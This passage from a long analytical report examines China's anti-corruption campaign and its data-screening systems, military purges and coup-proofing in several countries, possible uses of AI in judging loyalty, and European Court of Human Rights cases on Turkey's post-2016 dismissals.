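| 2025 | 983,000 |
| January–September 2026 | 680,000 |

The figures up to 2023 come from Pei, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from Newsgd's *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*. Investigators opened more than a million cases in 2025, according to The Nation's *China punishes 69 senior officials in 2025 graft crackdown* (2026). The latest official statement, the CCDI's *中央纪委国家监委通报2026年1至9月全国纪检监察机关监督检查审查调查情况* (2026), reports 800,000 new cases in the first nine months of 2026.

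Most of the people punished in China's anti-corruption campaign are not senior and keep their jobs. Of the 680,000 punished over nine months of 2026, 467,000 were villagers, company employees and others who were not officials. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) sorts its responses into four grades. In the same nine months, it and its local branches used the mildest grade, such as a warning talk or self-criticism, 696,000 times; the second, light penalties, 569,000 times; the third, heavy penalties such as major demotions, 65,000 times; and the gravest, which can lead to prosecution, 56,000 times. According to Xinhua's *China steps up judicial efforts to fight corruption* (2026), prosecutors charged 29,000 people with corruption and other duty-related crimes in 2025. That is about 3% of the number punished that year.

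So the headline totals greatly overstate the size of any purge. Political selection matters most among senior officials, where the number of punishments is small but rising. The authorities punished 105 officials of provincial or ministerial rank or above in the first nine months of 2026, up from 41 in the same period of 2025, according to *今年前九个月 全国纪检监察机关共接收信访举报314.4万件次* (Song, 2025). Part of the increase probably reflects the completion of investigations begun in 2025, when the authorities opened cases against 115 such officials.

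### Whether investigators choose targets by faction or by guilt

To answer this question, researchers have to compare officials who were investigated with similar officials who were not. Convictions can't answer it, because everyone convicted may be guilty.

Zhu and Zhang counted the officials of county rank and above whom prosecutors investigated in each of China's 31 provinces from 1996 to 2012, before Xi's campaign. They compared these counts with changes of provincial party secretary, using shared birthplaces, schools and workplaces to identify each secretary's likely patron in Beijing. When a client of one powerful patron replaced a client of a competing one, prosecutors investigated 13 to 17 more officials a year, an increase of 15–20% on the average of 83. Most of the rise came from the third year onwards.

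Rivalry explains the rise in investigations better than a newcomer's lack of friends to protect in the province, because investigations did not rise when a well-connected secretary replaced someone without a strong patron. The officials investigated may still have been corrupt, but the study shows that their chances of getting caught depended partly on who their boss had been.

Lorentzen and Lu examined the 322 people who sat on provincial party standing committees in 2012. By late 2015 the authorities had brought corruption cases against 27 of them as part of Xi's campaign. None of the 41 people with a potential tie to Xi was among the 27. If ties made no difference, about three of them would have been expected, and the probability of a result this lopsided would be 0.034. Ties to the other six members of the party's top committee gave no clear protection.

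The same study also found signs of a real clean-up. Among 23 cities that the World Bank had surveyed in 2012, the campaign later brought down more officials where private firms had complained more about corruption and the courts. City leaders who had been promoted despite poor economic results and no fast-track experience were more likely to face charges. Relatively few associates of Bo Xilai, Xi's most obvious rival, were accused. Lorentzen and Lu conclude that the campaign both attacked corruption and consolidated Xi's power.

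The finding about Xi's associates is suggestive but fragile, since it rests on about three missing cases. A shared home province is also only a rough sign of friendship. The associates might have been unusually honest, though Lorentzen and Lu note that reporting on the wealth of Xi's family makes this harder to believe.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that factions still explain much. Pei points out that punishments kept rising after Xi had removed his main known rivals in the first few years, and that many recent targets had been promoted under Xi. According to Journal of Democracy, Xi has since removed even his own protégés in the military. Li and Manion argue that officials below the top cannot reliably tell what the campaign's real purpose is. Ties to Xi probably protected people in the first three years, but officials can't safely count on them now. The choice of targets is still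 not neutral. In Pei's account, Xi has moved from removing rivals to enforcing obedience, which would put his own appointees at risk too.

### What the campaign has done to corruption

There is fairly good evidence that some kinds of corruption have declined. Lorentzen and Lu cite research by Chen and Kung, who found that politically connected firms used to buy public land at steep discounts and that the campaign sharply reduced this. Lorentzen and Lu also cite studies that found that imports of conspicuous luxury goods fell and that new car sales dropped in cities after surprise inspections. The consumption figures are weaker evidence, because officials who fear investigation may just hide their money better.

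The rising number of people punished is a poor measure of corruption, because it also depends on how hard investigators work and how many acts the code forbids. Pei suggests the rise may mean that the campaign is failing more than it is succeeding, since a successful one should eventually have fewer people to punish. His better argument is that Xi has increased secrecy and weakened the press and courts, which elsewhere help keep officials honest. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Twelve Years Later, Did China’s Sweeping Anticorruption Campaign Deliver?* (2024) likewise predicts that China will keep suppressing corruption without preventing it.

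The same post also presents the case that the campaign consolidated power. Zhou Yongkang, a former security chief, had led a rival power base, and his fall left Xi with more authority. Defenders reply that a campaign meant only to remove rivals would not have needed to last so long or reach so many people. A long, broad campaign can still both fight corruption and remove rivals, and honest cases against thousands of minor officials make a selective case against a rival look more credible.

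### Zero Trust

Selective enforcement used to depend on tips and confessions, and investigators had time to examine only a few people. Zhu and Zhang put the CCDI's central staff at about 2,000, too few to look far below the senior ranks. Linked databases let investigators search for leads among officials of every rank.

The best-described early system is Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the party's discipline bodies. According to the 2019 South China Morning Post article *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, it could draw on more than 150 protected central and local databases and map officials' relationships. It looked for events such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of an official, relative or friend. It then estimated the probability of corruption and alerted the authorities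 if that probability passed a threshold. Discipline officials had spent many hours labelling suspicious entries by hand to train it.

The system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 in 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative areas. Most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. One researcher said it was right in most cases but poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions. The report gives no error rate, and most of its sources were unnamed people who worked on the project, so the researcher's claim of accuracy deserves caution.

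Several localities in Hunan province nevertheless switched the system off. A researcher suggested that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". In Xiushui county, where it was still running, some officials objected that no law authorised a computer to search sensitive databases. A discipline official there said that nobody wanted to hand over data, but that they usually complied "with a bit of pressure". The developers had started in poor, remote places to avoid provoking powerful officials. Local governments could thus block a system that threatened their own staff, at least while Beijing did not insist on it.

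### Current supervision platforms

Beijing is now pushing harder for the use of data against corruption. Yang's *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (2026) reports that a January 2026 plenum of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection called for a digital system of discipline and supervision, with an emphasis on lawful and regulated use. Public tenders are a main target. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes new guidelines on AI checks of bids and the case of Feng Jiang, who managed state assets in Zhejiang province. Investigators detained him in January 2025 after software flagged several tenders, and found that he had taken bribes from bidders to pay off review committees. In Zhengzhou, officials used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to link data on public officials with bids in state asset auctions, according to News Minimalist's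 *Chinese local governments use AI to identify corruption*, a summary of press reports. These accounts describe successes and don't mention how many alerts uncovered no wrongdoing.

Data may already be replacing some denunciations. Accusations from the public fell from 996,000 in the first nine months of 2025 to 847,000 in the same period of 2026, but the leads that the discipline bodies handled rose from 1.98 million to 2.15 million. Inspections and confessions also produce leads, so the figures don't show how much of the change is due to software.

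The systems described in these reports look for money, which leaves better records than loyalty does. None of the reports shows software judging loyalty, but the same data could help an incumbent choose whom to investigate. Lorentzen and Lu found that a shared home province or workplace was a good predictor of actual connections to three fallen leaders. A discipline body with full personnel records could list a rival's likely associates in seconds, then check only those people's bank accounts, cars and contracts for evidence of offences.

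### Matching a subsidy list with officials' relatives

A simple rule shows how such a search works and where discretion enters. Suppose a county wants to find officials who have put their relatives on a list for poverty subsidies:

1. The welfare office supplies the name and national identity number of each recipient.
2. The personnel office supplies the officials' declared family members, and household registers add others.
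3. Software matches the two lists by identity number, because many people share a name.
4. It compares the matches with records of cars, property and companies.
5. An investigator visits the remaining households and checks who approved the payments.

A match at the third step proves very little, since an official's relative may be poor enough to qualify for the subsidy. In a hypothetical county with 2,000 officials and 16,000 relatives on record, 400 of the relatives receive the subsidy properly and 100 through favouritism. The software flags all 500, so only one flag in five is a real abuse. The fourth step keeps only the flags for people who appear to own a car or company. If these are 80 of the improper recipients and 20 of the proper ones, 80 of the remaining 100 flags are correct.

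The rule needs an ordinary database query, not AI, although a language model could help read scanned lists. Investigators can also check its results, which they can't do with a loyalty score. But if the county has time for only 20 visits, somebody must choose 20 of the 100 names. Drawing them at random would be fair. If the party secretary chooses, he has a longer list of vulnerable people than he had before, and he can skip his allies. An auditor could detect this by comparing how often alerts led to visits for his allies and for others, but only with access to the alerts that nobody pursued.

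### Officials who do less work

Investigations also change how the remaining officials work. Erik Wang's *Frightened Mandarins* (2022) compares local governments before and after inspections, using the fact that inspection teams reached different places at different times between 2012 and 2017. After inspections, local officials proposed less land for development. Wang argues that Chinese officials rely on informal practices to get routine tasks done, and that intensive monitoring frightens them away from these practices even when no corruption is involved.

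Wang found similar effects on land deals, revenue collection and environmental regulation, which fits better with officials avoiding risk in general than with the disappearance of corrupt projects, even though land deals are a common source of bribes. The campaign may also have affected who wants civil service jobs. SCCEI's *The Impact of Anticorruption Enforcement on China's Entry-Level Civil Servants* summarises a 2020 study by Jiang, Shao and Zhang, who found that each additional senior official investigated in a province was associated with 19–25% fewer significant college achievements among that year's recruits from the province. The researchers suggest that able candidates went elsewhere once the informal income had gone.

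Xi has acknowledged the problem. Pei describes a formula introduced in 2016 under which officials should not suffer for honest mistakes made through inexperience or in pursuit of development. The party also punishes inactivity. In 2025 it dealt with 119,418 cases of officials who failed to act, acted improperly or only pretended to act (Zhao 2026, *2025年全国查处违反中央八项规定精神问题290752起*). Officials may now be accused of building for show if they approve an ambitious project, or of neglect if they approve nothing.

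## Purges of military officers and their cost in war

China's campaign has also removed most of the generals at the top of its armed forces. Purging officers is riskier than purging civilian officials. An official who expects to be dismissed can sue or leak, but a general may be able to arrest the ruler first. The damage from a bad purge of officers is also harder to hide, because the remaining commanders may eventually have to fight a war.

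### How rulers guard against coups

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) studies how the regimes of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves against military coups. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power and was still ruling when Quinlivan wrote.

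These regimes gave the most sensitive posts to relatives, tribesmen or members of the ruler's sect. They built a second armed force to balance the regular army, and set up several security agencies to watch the army and one another. In 1973 Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the government, which showed the regime why it needed more than one agency. The regimes also trained regular officers in technical skills, and paid for all of these measures.

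Purges are not on Quinlivan's list, but later researchers count them as coup-proofing, along with promotion for loyalty and limits on training and communication.

In Quinlivan's account, the second army often fights well, but the two armies coordinate badly. Iraq's chief of staff said the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt gave its new Soviet tanks to the brigades that would lead its attack, while Syria gave many of its own to units that protected the regime.

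Researchers disagree about whether training officers and soldiers well puts a ruler at greater risk of a coup. Quinlivan thinks skilled officers are less likely to attempt one because they understand the risks, and easier to catch because they plan in detail. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that rulers who fear coups usually restrict training, since soldiers can use the same skills against the government. Her evidence from South Vietnam is strong, but both could be right about different countries.

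Coup-proofing may also achieve less than rulers hope. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coup-proofing gives rulers more time but that the underlying risk of a coup remains high.

### North and South Vietnam

Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army*, argues that authoritarian regimes facing serious coup threats tend to squander their military power. Regimes without such threats, but with ambitious foreign goals, are likely to build armies much like those of democracies. In *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016), she contrasts two sets of practices:

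| Activity | To win wars | To prevent coups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | For competence | For loyalty, and against proven fighting skill |
| Training | Frequent and realistic | Rare, small-scale and away from the capital |
| Command | One clear chain, with authority in the field | Central control, overlapping chains, frequent rotation |
| Information | Officers share it freely | Officers may not confer, and informers watch them |

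South Vietnam mostly matched the last column. President Ngo Dinh Diem survived a coup attempt in 1960 and died in a coup in 1963. Nguyen Van Thieu, who led the country from 1965, had taken part in coup plotting. One of his generals later said that Thieu kept good men out of leading posts because he feared they would overthrow him. After 1963, the country's leaders also distrusted officers with close ties to the Americans, and these officers were often the most competent.

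In the first half of 1969, 66% of South Vietnam's manoeuvre battalions did no training, and only 4% trained for a month or more. Diem bypassed the general staff and gave orders from his palace to corps and division commanders. He and Thieu kept the airborne troops, marines and rangers under separate chains of command, so that each could act against the others. Under Diem, there were so many informers that some generals hesitated to plan operations with their own staffs.

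North Vietnam was also a dictatorship that interfered heavily in its army, but it had no history of coups, and its senior officers came from the top of the ruling party. It promoted officers largely on military skill. Political officers served in every unit but generally left combat decisions to the commander, and units openly discussed their mistakes.

South Vietnam's 1st Division was an exception. It served near the northern border, close to the enemy and too far from Saigon to stage a coup. Its commander, Ngo Quang Truong, chose battalion commanders based on their records and trained his men realistically. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, finds that the division fought about as well as North Vietnamese units.

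But Truong's success eventually made Thieu suspicious of him. On 10 March 1975, as North Vietnam attacked, Thieu ordered the airborne troops under Truong's command back to Saigon, apparently because he feared a coup. The fear had some basis, because a former premier, Nguyen Cao Ky, later admitted that he had begun approaching officers about removing Thieu. Truong had to rearrange his defences during the offensive, and his region collapsed within weeks. The recall was only one cause of the defeat, because South Vietnam was also outnumbered there and had lost American military support.

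### Whether coup-proofing causes the weakness

Rulers who fear coups may already command weak armies. A poor government with a divided elite will struggle to train its troops even if it purges nobody, and it is also more likely to face a coup. A simple comparison of coup-proofed armies with others would therefore exaggerate the damage that coup-proofing does.

Talmadge's comparison reduces this problem but does not remove it. Both Vietnams were poor, authoritarian and recently under French rule, but North Vietnam had a stronger claim to nationalism and more experience of fighting the French. The 1st Division is better evidence because it belonged to the same state and army as the units that fought badly. But Truong got the command after putting down a revolt on the government's behalf, and his unusual skill as a general might explain some of the difference.

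In Iraq, Saddam Hussein routinely removed competent officers until he realised that he could lose power if he lost the war against Iran. He then promoted on merit and encouraged training, and his army fought much better in 1987–88, according to Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, also attributes the improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the threats against him. Iraq's wealth and society could hardly have changed so quickly, so coup-proofing had probably caused much of the army's earlier poor performance.

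### When dictators purge their officers

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed, rather than when they are most afraid, because officers who see a purge coming may attempt a coup first. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and Musharraf's supporters overthrew Sharif within 17 hours.

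Sudduth's model has two periods. Let p₁ be the officers' chance of carrying out a successful coup now, p₂ the chance they expect to have later, and c the severity of the purge, which reduces their later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The officers will tolerate the purge if waiting leaves them at least as strong as they are now:

c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1

Suppose a coup has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 30% chance next year. The ruler can purge up to c = 2, which holds next year's chance at 10%. If the officers already have a 30% chance today, any purge gives them a reason to act at once.

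Sudduth tested the idea on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to identify purges. She found purges in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years. Leaders who had seized power in a coup were less likely than others to be overthrown by another in their first few years, probably because everyone had just seen how much armed support they had. They were also more likely to purge during those years. More generally, leaders purged more, and removed higher-ranking officers, when their estimated coup risk fell below its usual level for their country.

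News reports miss some purges, and nobody can observe the risk of a coup directly, so estimates of how purges affect that risk are rough. Rivera, who also studies coups in autocracies, expects purges to increase it. Sudduth's 2026 article reports that purges in the previous three years reduce the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13%. But if rulers purge when they are already safe, the purges don't cause all of that reduction.

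### Stalin's purge and the defeats of 1941

The most famous military purge began in 1937. Stalin had Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders shot that June. By the usual count, the purge removed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals, 13 of its 15 army commanders and 154 of its 186 division commanders.

Historians once thought that Stalin's purge of the Red Army had removed a quarter to a half of all officers. The historian Roger Reese, working from Soviet records, counted about 34,000 officers discharged in 1937–38. The army had reinstated about 11,500 of them by 1940. Reese puts the share purged at under 8% even in the worst year, because the officer corps was much larger than earlier writers had assumed.

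The army then performed badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. The Soviet Union won, but about 127,000 of its soldiers died or disappeared, compared with about 26,000 Finns. In 1941 the German army captured some three million Soviet soldiers in about six months.

The purge probably contributed to both disasters. It put inexperienced men in charge of divisions and armies, and the survivors learned that initiative was dangerous. In 1937 Stalin also gave political commissars back the power to share command. Talmadge counts the Soviet Union of 1937–41 among the regimes that organised their armies to prevent coups.

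But the Red Army more than tripled in size between 1937 and June 1941, and would have been desperately short of trained officers even without the purge. Stalin also ignored repeated warnings of the German invasion. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, though France had not purged its generals. The Red Army won a major battle against Japan in August 1939, a year after the worst of the purge. The purge therefore does not seem to have been the main cause of the defeats of 1941, though it must have made them worse.

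Stalin later changed course, as Saddam did. He reinstated some purged officers and gave his commanders more authority as the German threat grew. Talmadge attributes the army's improved performance to these changes and to Allied aid.

### Turkey after 2016

On 27 July 2016, less than two weeks after the failed coup, Turkey's government discharged 149 generals and admirals, about 40% of the total. In December the American general Curtis Scaparrotti, NATO's top commander in Europe, said that about 150 Turkish officers had left NATO's command staffs and that the loss of their skills had hurt his own staff. The Turkish navy's scoring system penalised officers like these for foreign postings and good ratings.

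The air force probably suffered most, since pilots had bombed parliament during the coup attempt and replacements take years to train. The press and think tanks estimated that several hundred pilots were dismissed. By one widely repeated estimate, the air force had only 0.8 pilots left for each F-16, when it would normally want more than one. These figures are hard to check, but the government evidently saw a shortage, because it issued a decree in August 2016 allowing former pilots to return.

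Yet Turkey sent troops into northern Syria that same month. Its forces lost dozens of soldiers and took until February 2017 to capture the town of al-Bab from Islamic State. They captured the Syrian city of Afrin in two months in 2018, and in early 2020 they used armed drones to destroy many of the Syrian army's vehicles.

The purge did not prevent Turkey from fighting limited campaigns. But Turkey's opponents had little or no air force, and drones reduced its dependence on fighter pilots. These campaigns don't show how well the purged forces would do against a strong conventional army, or how much better they would have done with the dismissed officers.

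### The removals in China's army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. In 2022 the commission consisted of Xi and six generals. Five of the six have since been removed or placed under investigation. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the two most prominent, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that China formally removed them from the state commission on 28 August over suspected serious violations of discipline and law.

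The only general left is Zhang Shengmin, who helps run the military's internal discipline. The party promoted him to its Politburo in October, according to *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026).

The purge extends far below the commission. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom China officially purged between 2022 and February 2026. CSIS's *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* adds 65 others who had disappeared or missed meetings they were expected to attend. Some of those 65 may have been ill or retired, so the total of 101 is an upper estimate. Fravel's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* puts the number of top PLA posts at roughly 176. The 101 officers may include successive holders of the same post, so the share of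 posts that lost their holders may be lower than 57% (101 of 176).

The removals continued in June 2026, when six more generals lost their seats in the national legislature (Zhang, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*, 2026). By August newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts (CNA, *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild*, 2026).

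The military cost is uncertain because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Sudduth notes that Zhang Youxia and Liu were among the few senior commanders with combat experience, which they gained in the border conflict with Vietnam. She expects that developing their replacements will take several years. But the corruption charges may be partly true. Bloomberg reported in 2024, citing people familiar with American intelligence, that corruption had left China with missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Removing the officers responsible would strengthen the army.

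Xi's motives are also unclear. Under Talmadge's theory, a one-party state with little history of coups should have little need to weaken its army. The purge might mean that China has become more like a one-man dictatorship, or that Xi has a goal other than preventing a coup. Sudduth's theory fits better, because Xi removed his top generals without visible backlash, which suggests that they were in no position to resist.

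The purge makes China more dangerous to its neighbours in one way and less dangerous in another. Sudduth argues that it leaves fewer people able to punish Xi for a reckless war, but also leaves his army less able to win one. She thinks leaders who plan to go to war soon are unlikely to remove their most experienced commanders first.

### The dismissals of senior American officers

An American president can remove a senior commander from a post without proving misconduct, and the commander then usually retires. Dismissing an officer from the service in peacetime, however, generally requires a court-martial.

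In February 2025 Trump removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Charles Q. Brown, less than halfway through his four-year term. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also replaced the head of the navy, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the air force's second-in-command and the services' top lawyers. Officers removed later in 2025 included General Timothy Haugh, who ran the National Security Agency, Vice Admiral Shoshana Chatfield, who represented the United States on NATO's military committee, and Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In April 2026 the army's chief of staff, General Randy George, retired early at Hegseth's request.

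The administration gave few specific reasons, though it cited a loss of confidence in Chatfield and Kruse. Hegseth defended the February dismissals by saying that presidents choose their own advisers and that he did not want military lawyers to be "roadblocks" to orders. In September 2025 he told an audience of generals and admirals that the military had promoted too many leaders because of their race or sex.

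There is good evidence that officers' perceived views on diversity influenced who was dismissed. Before taking office, Hegseth called for Brown's dismissal and the removal of any general involved in diversity programmes. The American Accountability Foundation, which also published lists of civil servants, had sent him the names of 20 officers it wanted removed, reportedly including Chatfield.

The evidence that officers were tested for personal loyalty to Trump is weaker. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, said she had urged him to fire Haugh for disloyalty, but the administration never confirmed that as the reason. Kruse lost his post after his agency's early assessment suggested that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The timing is suspicious but does not prove the motive. Trump has said that Brown's successor, Dan Caine, once put on a "Make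 America Great Again" hat, but Caine denied this to the Senate.

Five former defence secretaries called the February dismissals reckless and asked Congress to investigate. A president is entitled to commanders who will carry out lawful policies, and the officers removed are a small share of the roughly 800 American generals and admirals. The removals may do little military harm if the successors are equally able. They would do more if intelligence chiefs concluded from Kruse's case that they should avoid unwelcome assessments. There is no public evidence that software helped select any of these officers for removal.

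### What AI could change

Better information about loyalty might allow a ruler to spare good officers. Thieu could trust Truong with a strong division, at least for a time, because Truong had fought for the government against a revolt. If AI could show an officer's loyalty as convincingly as that did, rulers would have less reason to fear competent officers.

Current methods of inferring loyalty are far less reliable than that. If three of a country's 300 generals were plotting a coup, a tool that was right nine times in ten would also flag about 30 loyal ones. A frightened ruler might dismiss everyone it flagged, about a tenth of the country's generals.

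More accurate software could do more damage. According to Talmadge, rulers who fear coups remove officers for winning battles, because other soldiers would follow a successful officer against the government. A model that accurately predicted who could lead a coup would probably pick out officers with combat experience, wide contacts and devoted troops. It could find some of them from service records alone, by working out who had served with whom. Turkey's scorecard was much cruder, but it also counted success against officers.

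AI might instead let rulers relax other restrictions. South Vietnam stopped its officers from conferring partly because officers who could plan an operation together could also plan a coup. A ruler who could monitor every call and every unit's location might risk allowing more cooperation and larger exercises, if officers were still willing to speak frankly.

It is much less certain that automated weapons will reduce the need for loyal officers. *AI-Enabled Coups* predicts that they could, but no country has yet tested this by replacing its officer corps with machines. Turkey's drones took over some of the work of pilots but still needed crews, technicians and commanders.

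Quinlivan's arithmetic shows why a ruler might want such weapons. A community needs more than 70,000 members to supply one division of 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, even if every man of that age serves. Saddam's tribe made up only about 0.1% of Iraq's population, so he had to rely on outsiders. Automated forces could free a ruler from that limit, but whoever controlled their software would have the advantage that Nazim Kzar had in 1973. A cautious ruler would probably divide control among rival groups, and the forces might then coordinate as badly as Iraq's two armies did.

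## Challenging a dismissal based on opaque algorithmic evidence

A general who loses his command can seldom contest the decision. A civil servant often can, at least on paper. To do so in practice she needs five things, and an algorithm can get in the way of each:

| What she needs | How an algorithm can get in the way |
| --- | --- |
| Notice of the accusation | The screening is secret, so the letter cites only a general power |
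| Reasons | The software gives a score without showing what produced it |
| The evidence | The state classifies the data, or a supplier calls the model a trade secret |
| An independent reviewer | Thousands of cases arrive at once, and reviewers defer to the software |
| A remedy | Corrections take years, or one agency corrects a score that others have already copied |

The lack of one safeguard can make the others useless. Dorothy Bailey, who was dismissed under Truman's loyalty programme, could appeal but could not rebut accusers she could not identify. A judge could at least have questioned those accusers in private, but if a neural network produced the accusation, even the official who signed the dismissal letter may not know the reason for it.

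### Turkey's review commission

Turkey's emergency decrees gave no individual reasons, and for more than a year the people they named had nowhere to take their cases. The government dismissed Gökhan Köksal, a primary school teacher, in September 2016, and he applied to the European Court of Human Rights two months later. *After ECtHR, Turkey’s Top Court Rejects To Review Purge Cases* (Ayasun, 2017) reports that the European court rejected his application because he first had to apply to Turkey's new Inquiry Commission on the State of Emergency Measures. Turkey's Constitutional Court then rejected 70,771 applications on the same ground (Ayasun, 2017). The commission issued its first decisions in December 2017, about 15 months after Köksal lost his job.

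The commission worked from written files and held no hearings. Turkish Minute reported early on that it had 250 staff and had accepted 6,000 of the 77,900 applications decided so far, or about 8%. Bianet's *State of Emergency Commission Rejects 88,700 Applications Since 2017* gives a later count of 9,600 acceptances in 98,300 decisions. When the commission finished in January 2023, it had accepted 17,960 of 127,292 applications, about 14%.

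These figures imply that the commission accepted about 29% of the last 29,000 cases. Criminal courts may have acquitted many of those applicants by then, or the commission may have left the weakest accusations until last. Either way, the people with the best chance of winning seem to have waited longest. The overall acceptance rate is a poor guide to how many dismissals were wrong, because applicants had to answer accusations without seeing the evidence.

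People whom the commission rejected could go to the administrative courts, then to the Constitutional Court and finally back to the European Court of Human Rights. Many have only recently reached that last court, which received a "substantial number" of such applications from mid-October 2025, according to Turkish Minute (2025). It expected so many more that it introduced special filing rules from January 2026, set out in its *Special measures for administrative processing of a possible large influx of applications* (2025). In June 2026, nearly ten years after the coup attempt, it asked Turkey whether one group of dismissals had been lawful and foreseeable, and whether a lifetime ban on public service was proportionate (Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR questions Turkey over post-coup dismissal of civil servants*).

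### Pişkin v. Turkey

Hamit Pişkin could sue in the labour courts because no decree named him, and his case moved faster as a result. The Ankara Development Agency, where he worked as an expert, dismissed him itself in July 2016 under an emergency decree that required public bodies to remove anyone they considered linked to a terrorist organisation.

The dismissal letter cited only the decree. The agency also had to send the social security office a form giving one of 36 codes for the reason, and it chose code 22, "other reasons". When Pişkin wrote to ask what he had done, the agency replied that its board had the power to end contracts. The labour court heard two of his colleagues testify that they had never noticed any link between him and the Gülen movement. It ruled against him the same day because the right body had acted under a valid decree. Three higher courts left that ruling in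 place.

In *Case of Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an emergency might justify a quick dismissal procedure, but a court then had to examine the facts. The Turkish judges had full power to review the dismissal but never asked what evidence the agency had. In the European Court's view, they had deprived themselves of that power. It found violations of Pişkin's rights to a fair hearing and to private life but rejected his claim for financial losses.

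One of the judges, Pauliine Koskelo, argued in a separate opinion reproduced by Lexploria that the problem began earlier. Pişkin did not know exactly what the accusation was or what evidence supported it, so there was almost nothing to review. She seems right. If judges check only that the proper board signed the letter, their decision will be the same whether the board relied on gossip, a spreadsheet or a language model.

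Turkish judges have sometimes been stricter. In July 2020, the Constitutional Court ruled in favor of a medical secretary and a nursery cleaner because lower courts had dismissed their claims without examining the merits (Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Press Release concerning the Judgment Finding a Violation* (2020)). But the European Court of Human Rights has kept finding the same fault. In *Felemez and Others*, it ruled that Turkish courts had given no reasons and ignored the applicants' main arguments (Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court rules Turkey violated fair trial rights in dismissal cases*). In three other cases, it awarded a total of 8,250 euros (Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR rules Turkey violated right to a fair trial in 3 cases*). Awards this small are unlikely to deter a government from dismissing people without evidence.

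### Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye and the ByLock convictions

Officials had linked the phone of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, the Kayseri teacher, to the messaging app ByLock, and he faced prison as well as dismissal. Under Turkish law, his conviction for belonging to an armed terrorist organisation required proof that he had knowingly joined its hierarchy and intended to further its violent aims. The courts treated the use of ByLock as proof of all this, regardless of what the messages said or who received them.

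The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held in September 2023 that Turkish courts had attached criminal liability to users of the ByLock messaging app "in a virtually automatic manner". Turkey's Court of Cassation had described the Gülen movement as having seven layers and accepted that people in the first two might not know its methods or goals. ByLock use alone could not show which layer someone belonged to.

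The Strasbourg court also found the trial unfair. Turkey's government told it that the raw server data could not be released because they covered more than 100,000 users, needed special software to read and would expose other people's private information. The court accepted that such reasons might be legitimate, but no Turkish court had given them to Yalçınkaya. The Turkish courts also had not answered his request for an independent examination of the data or his objection that different official lists of ByLock users did not match. An appeal court asked the police for his messages and contacts but ruled without waiting for them, and they reached the file after his conviction was final.

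According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023), the judges voted 11 to 6 that Turkey had punished Yalçınkaya without a proper legal basis and 16 to 1 that his trial was unfair. They unanimously found that Turkey had violated his freedom of association by using his union membership against him. However, the court saw too little reason to doubt that he had used the app, and it accepted that using it could suggest some connection with the Gülen movement.

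A government could use the same arguments to withhold an AI model trained on thousands of personnel files, and the court might allow it. But if the court followed *Yalçınkaya*, the accused person would be entitled to see the material about her, learn why the rest was secret and get answers to her specific objections. If she could not test the evidence herself, judges would have to examine it more closely. These rules are for criminal trials, however, and European law protects people less when they lose only their jobs.

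About 8,500 similar applications were already waiting, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023) notes. The Turkish justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, called the ruling unacceptable because Turkish courts at every level had found the evidence sufficient, Euronews (2023) reported. The later judgments came in batches:

- In July 2025 the court found the same two trial-related violations for 239 people. Yeşil (2025), in *The ECtHR’s Demirhan Judgment*, treats the ruling as evidence of systemic failings in Turkish courts.
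- In December 2025 it ruled for another 2,420, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *From Evidence to Assumption* (2026).
- In September 2026 it ruled for 947 more, most of them only on the fairness of their trials (Samanyolu Haber's *AİHM’den Türkiye aleyhine emsal karar* (2026)).

The Grand Chamber also ruled for Şaban Yasak. MLSA's *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 ‘ByLock’ cases* had described his case as a test of convictions that combined ByLock with other evidence, so the principle now seems to cover more than convictions based on the app alone.

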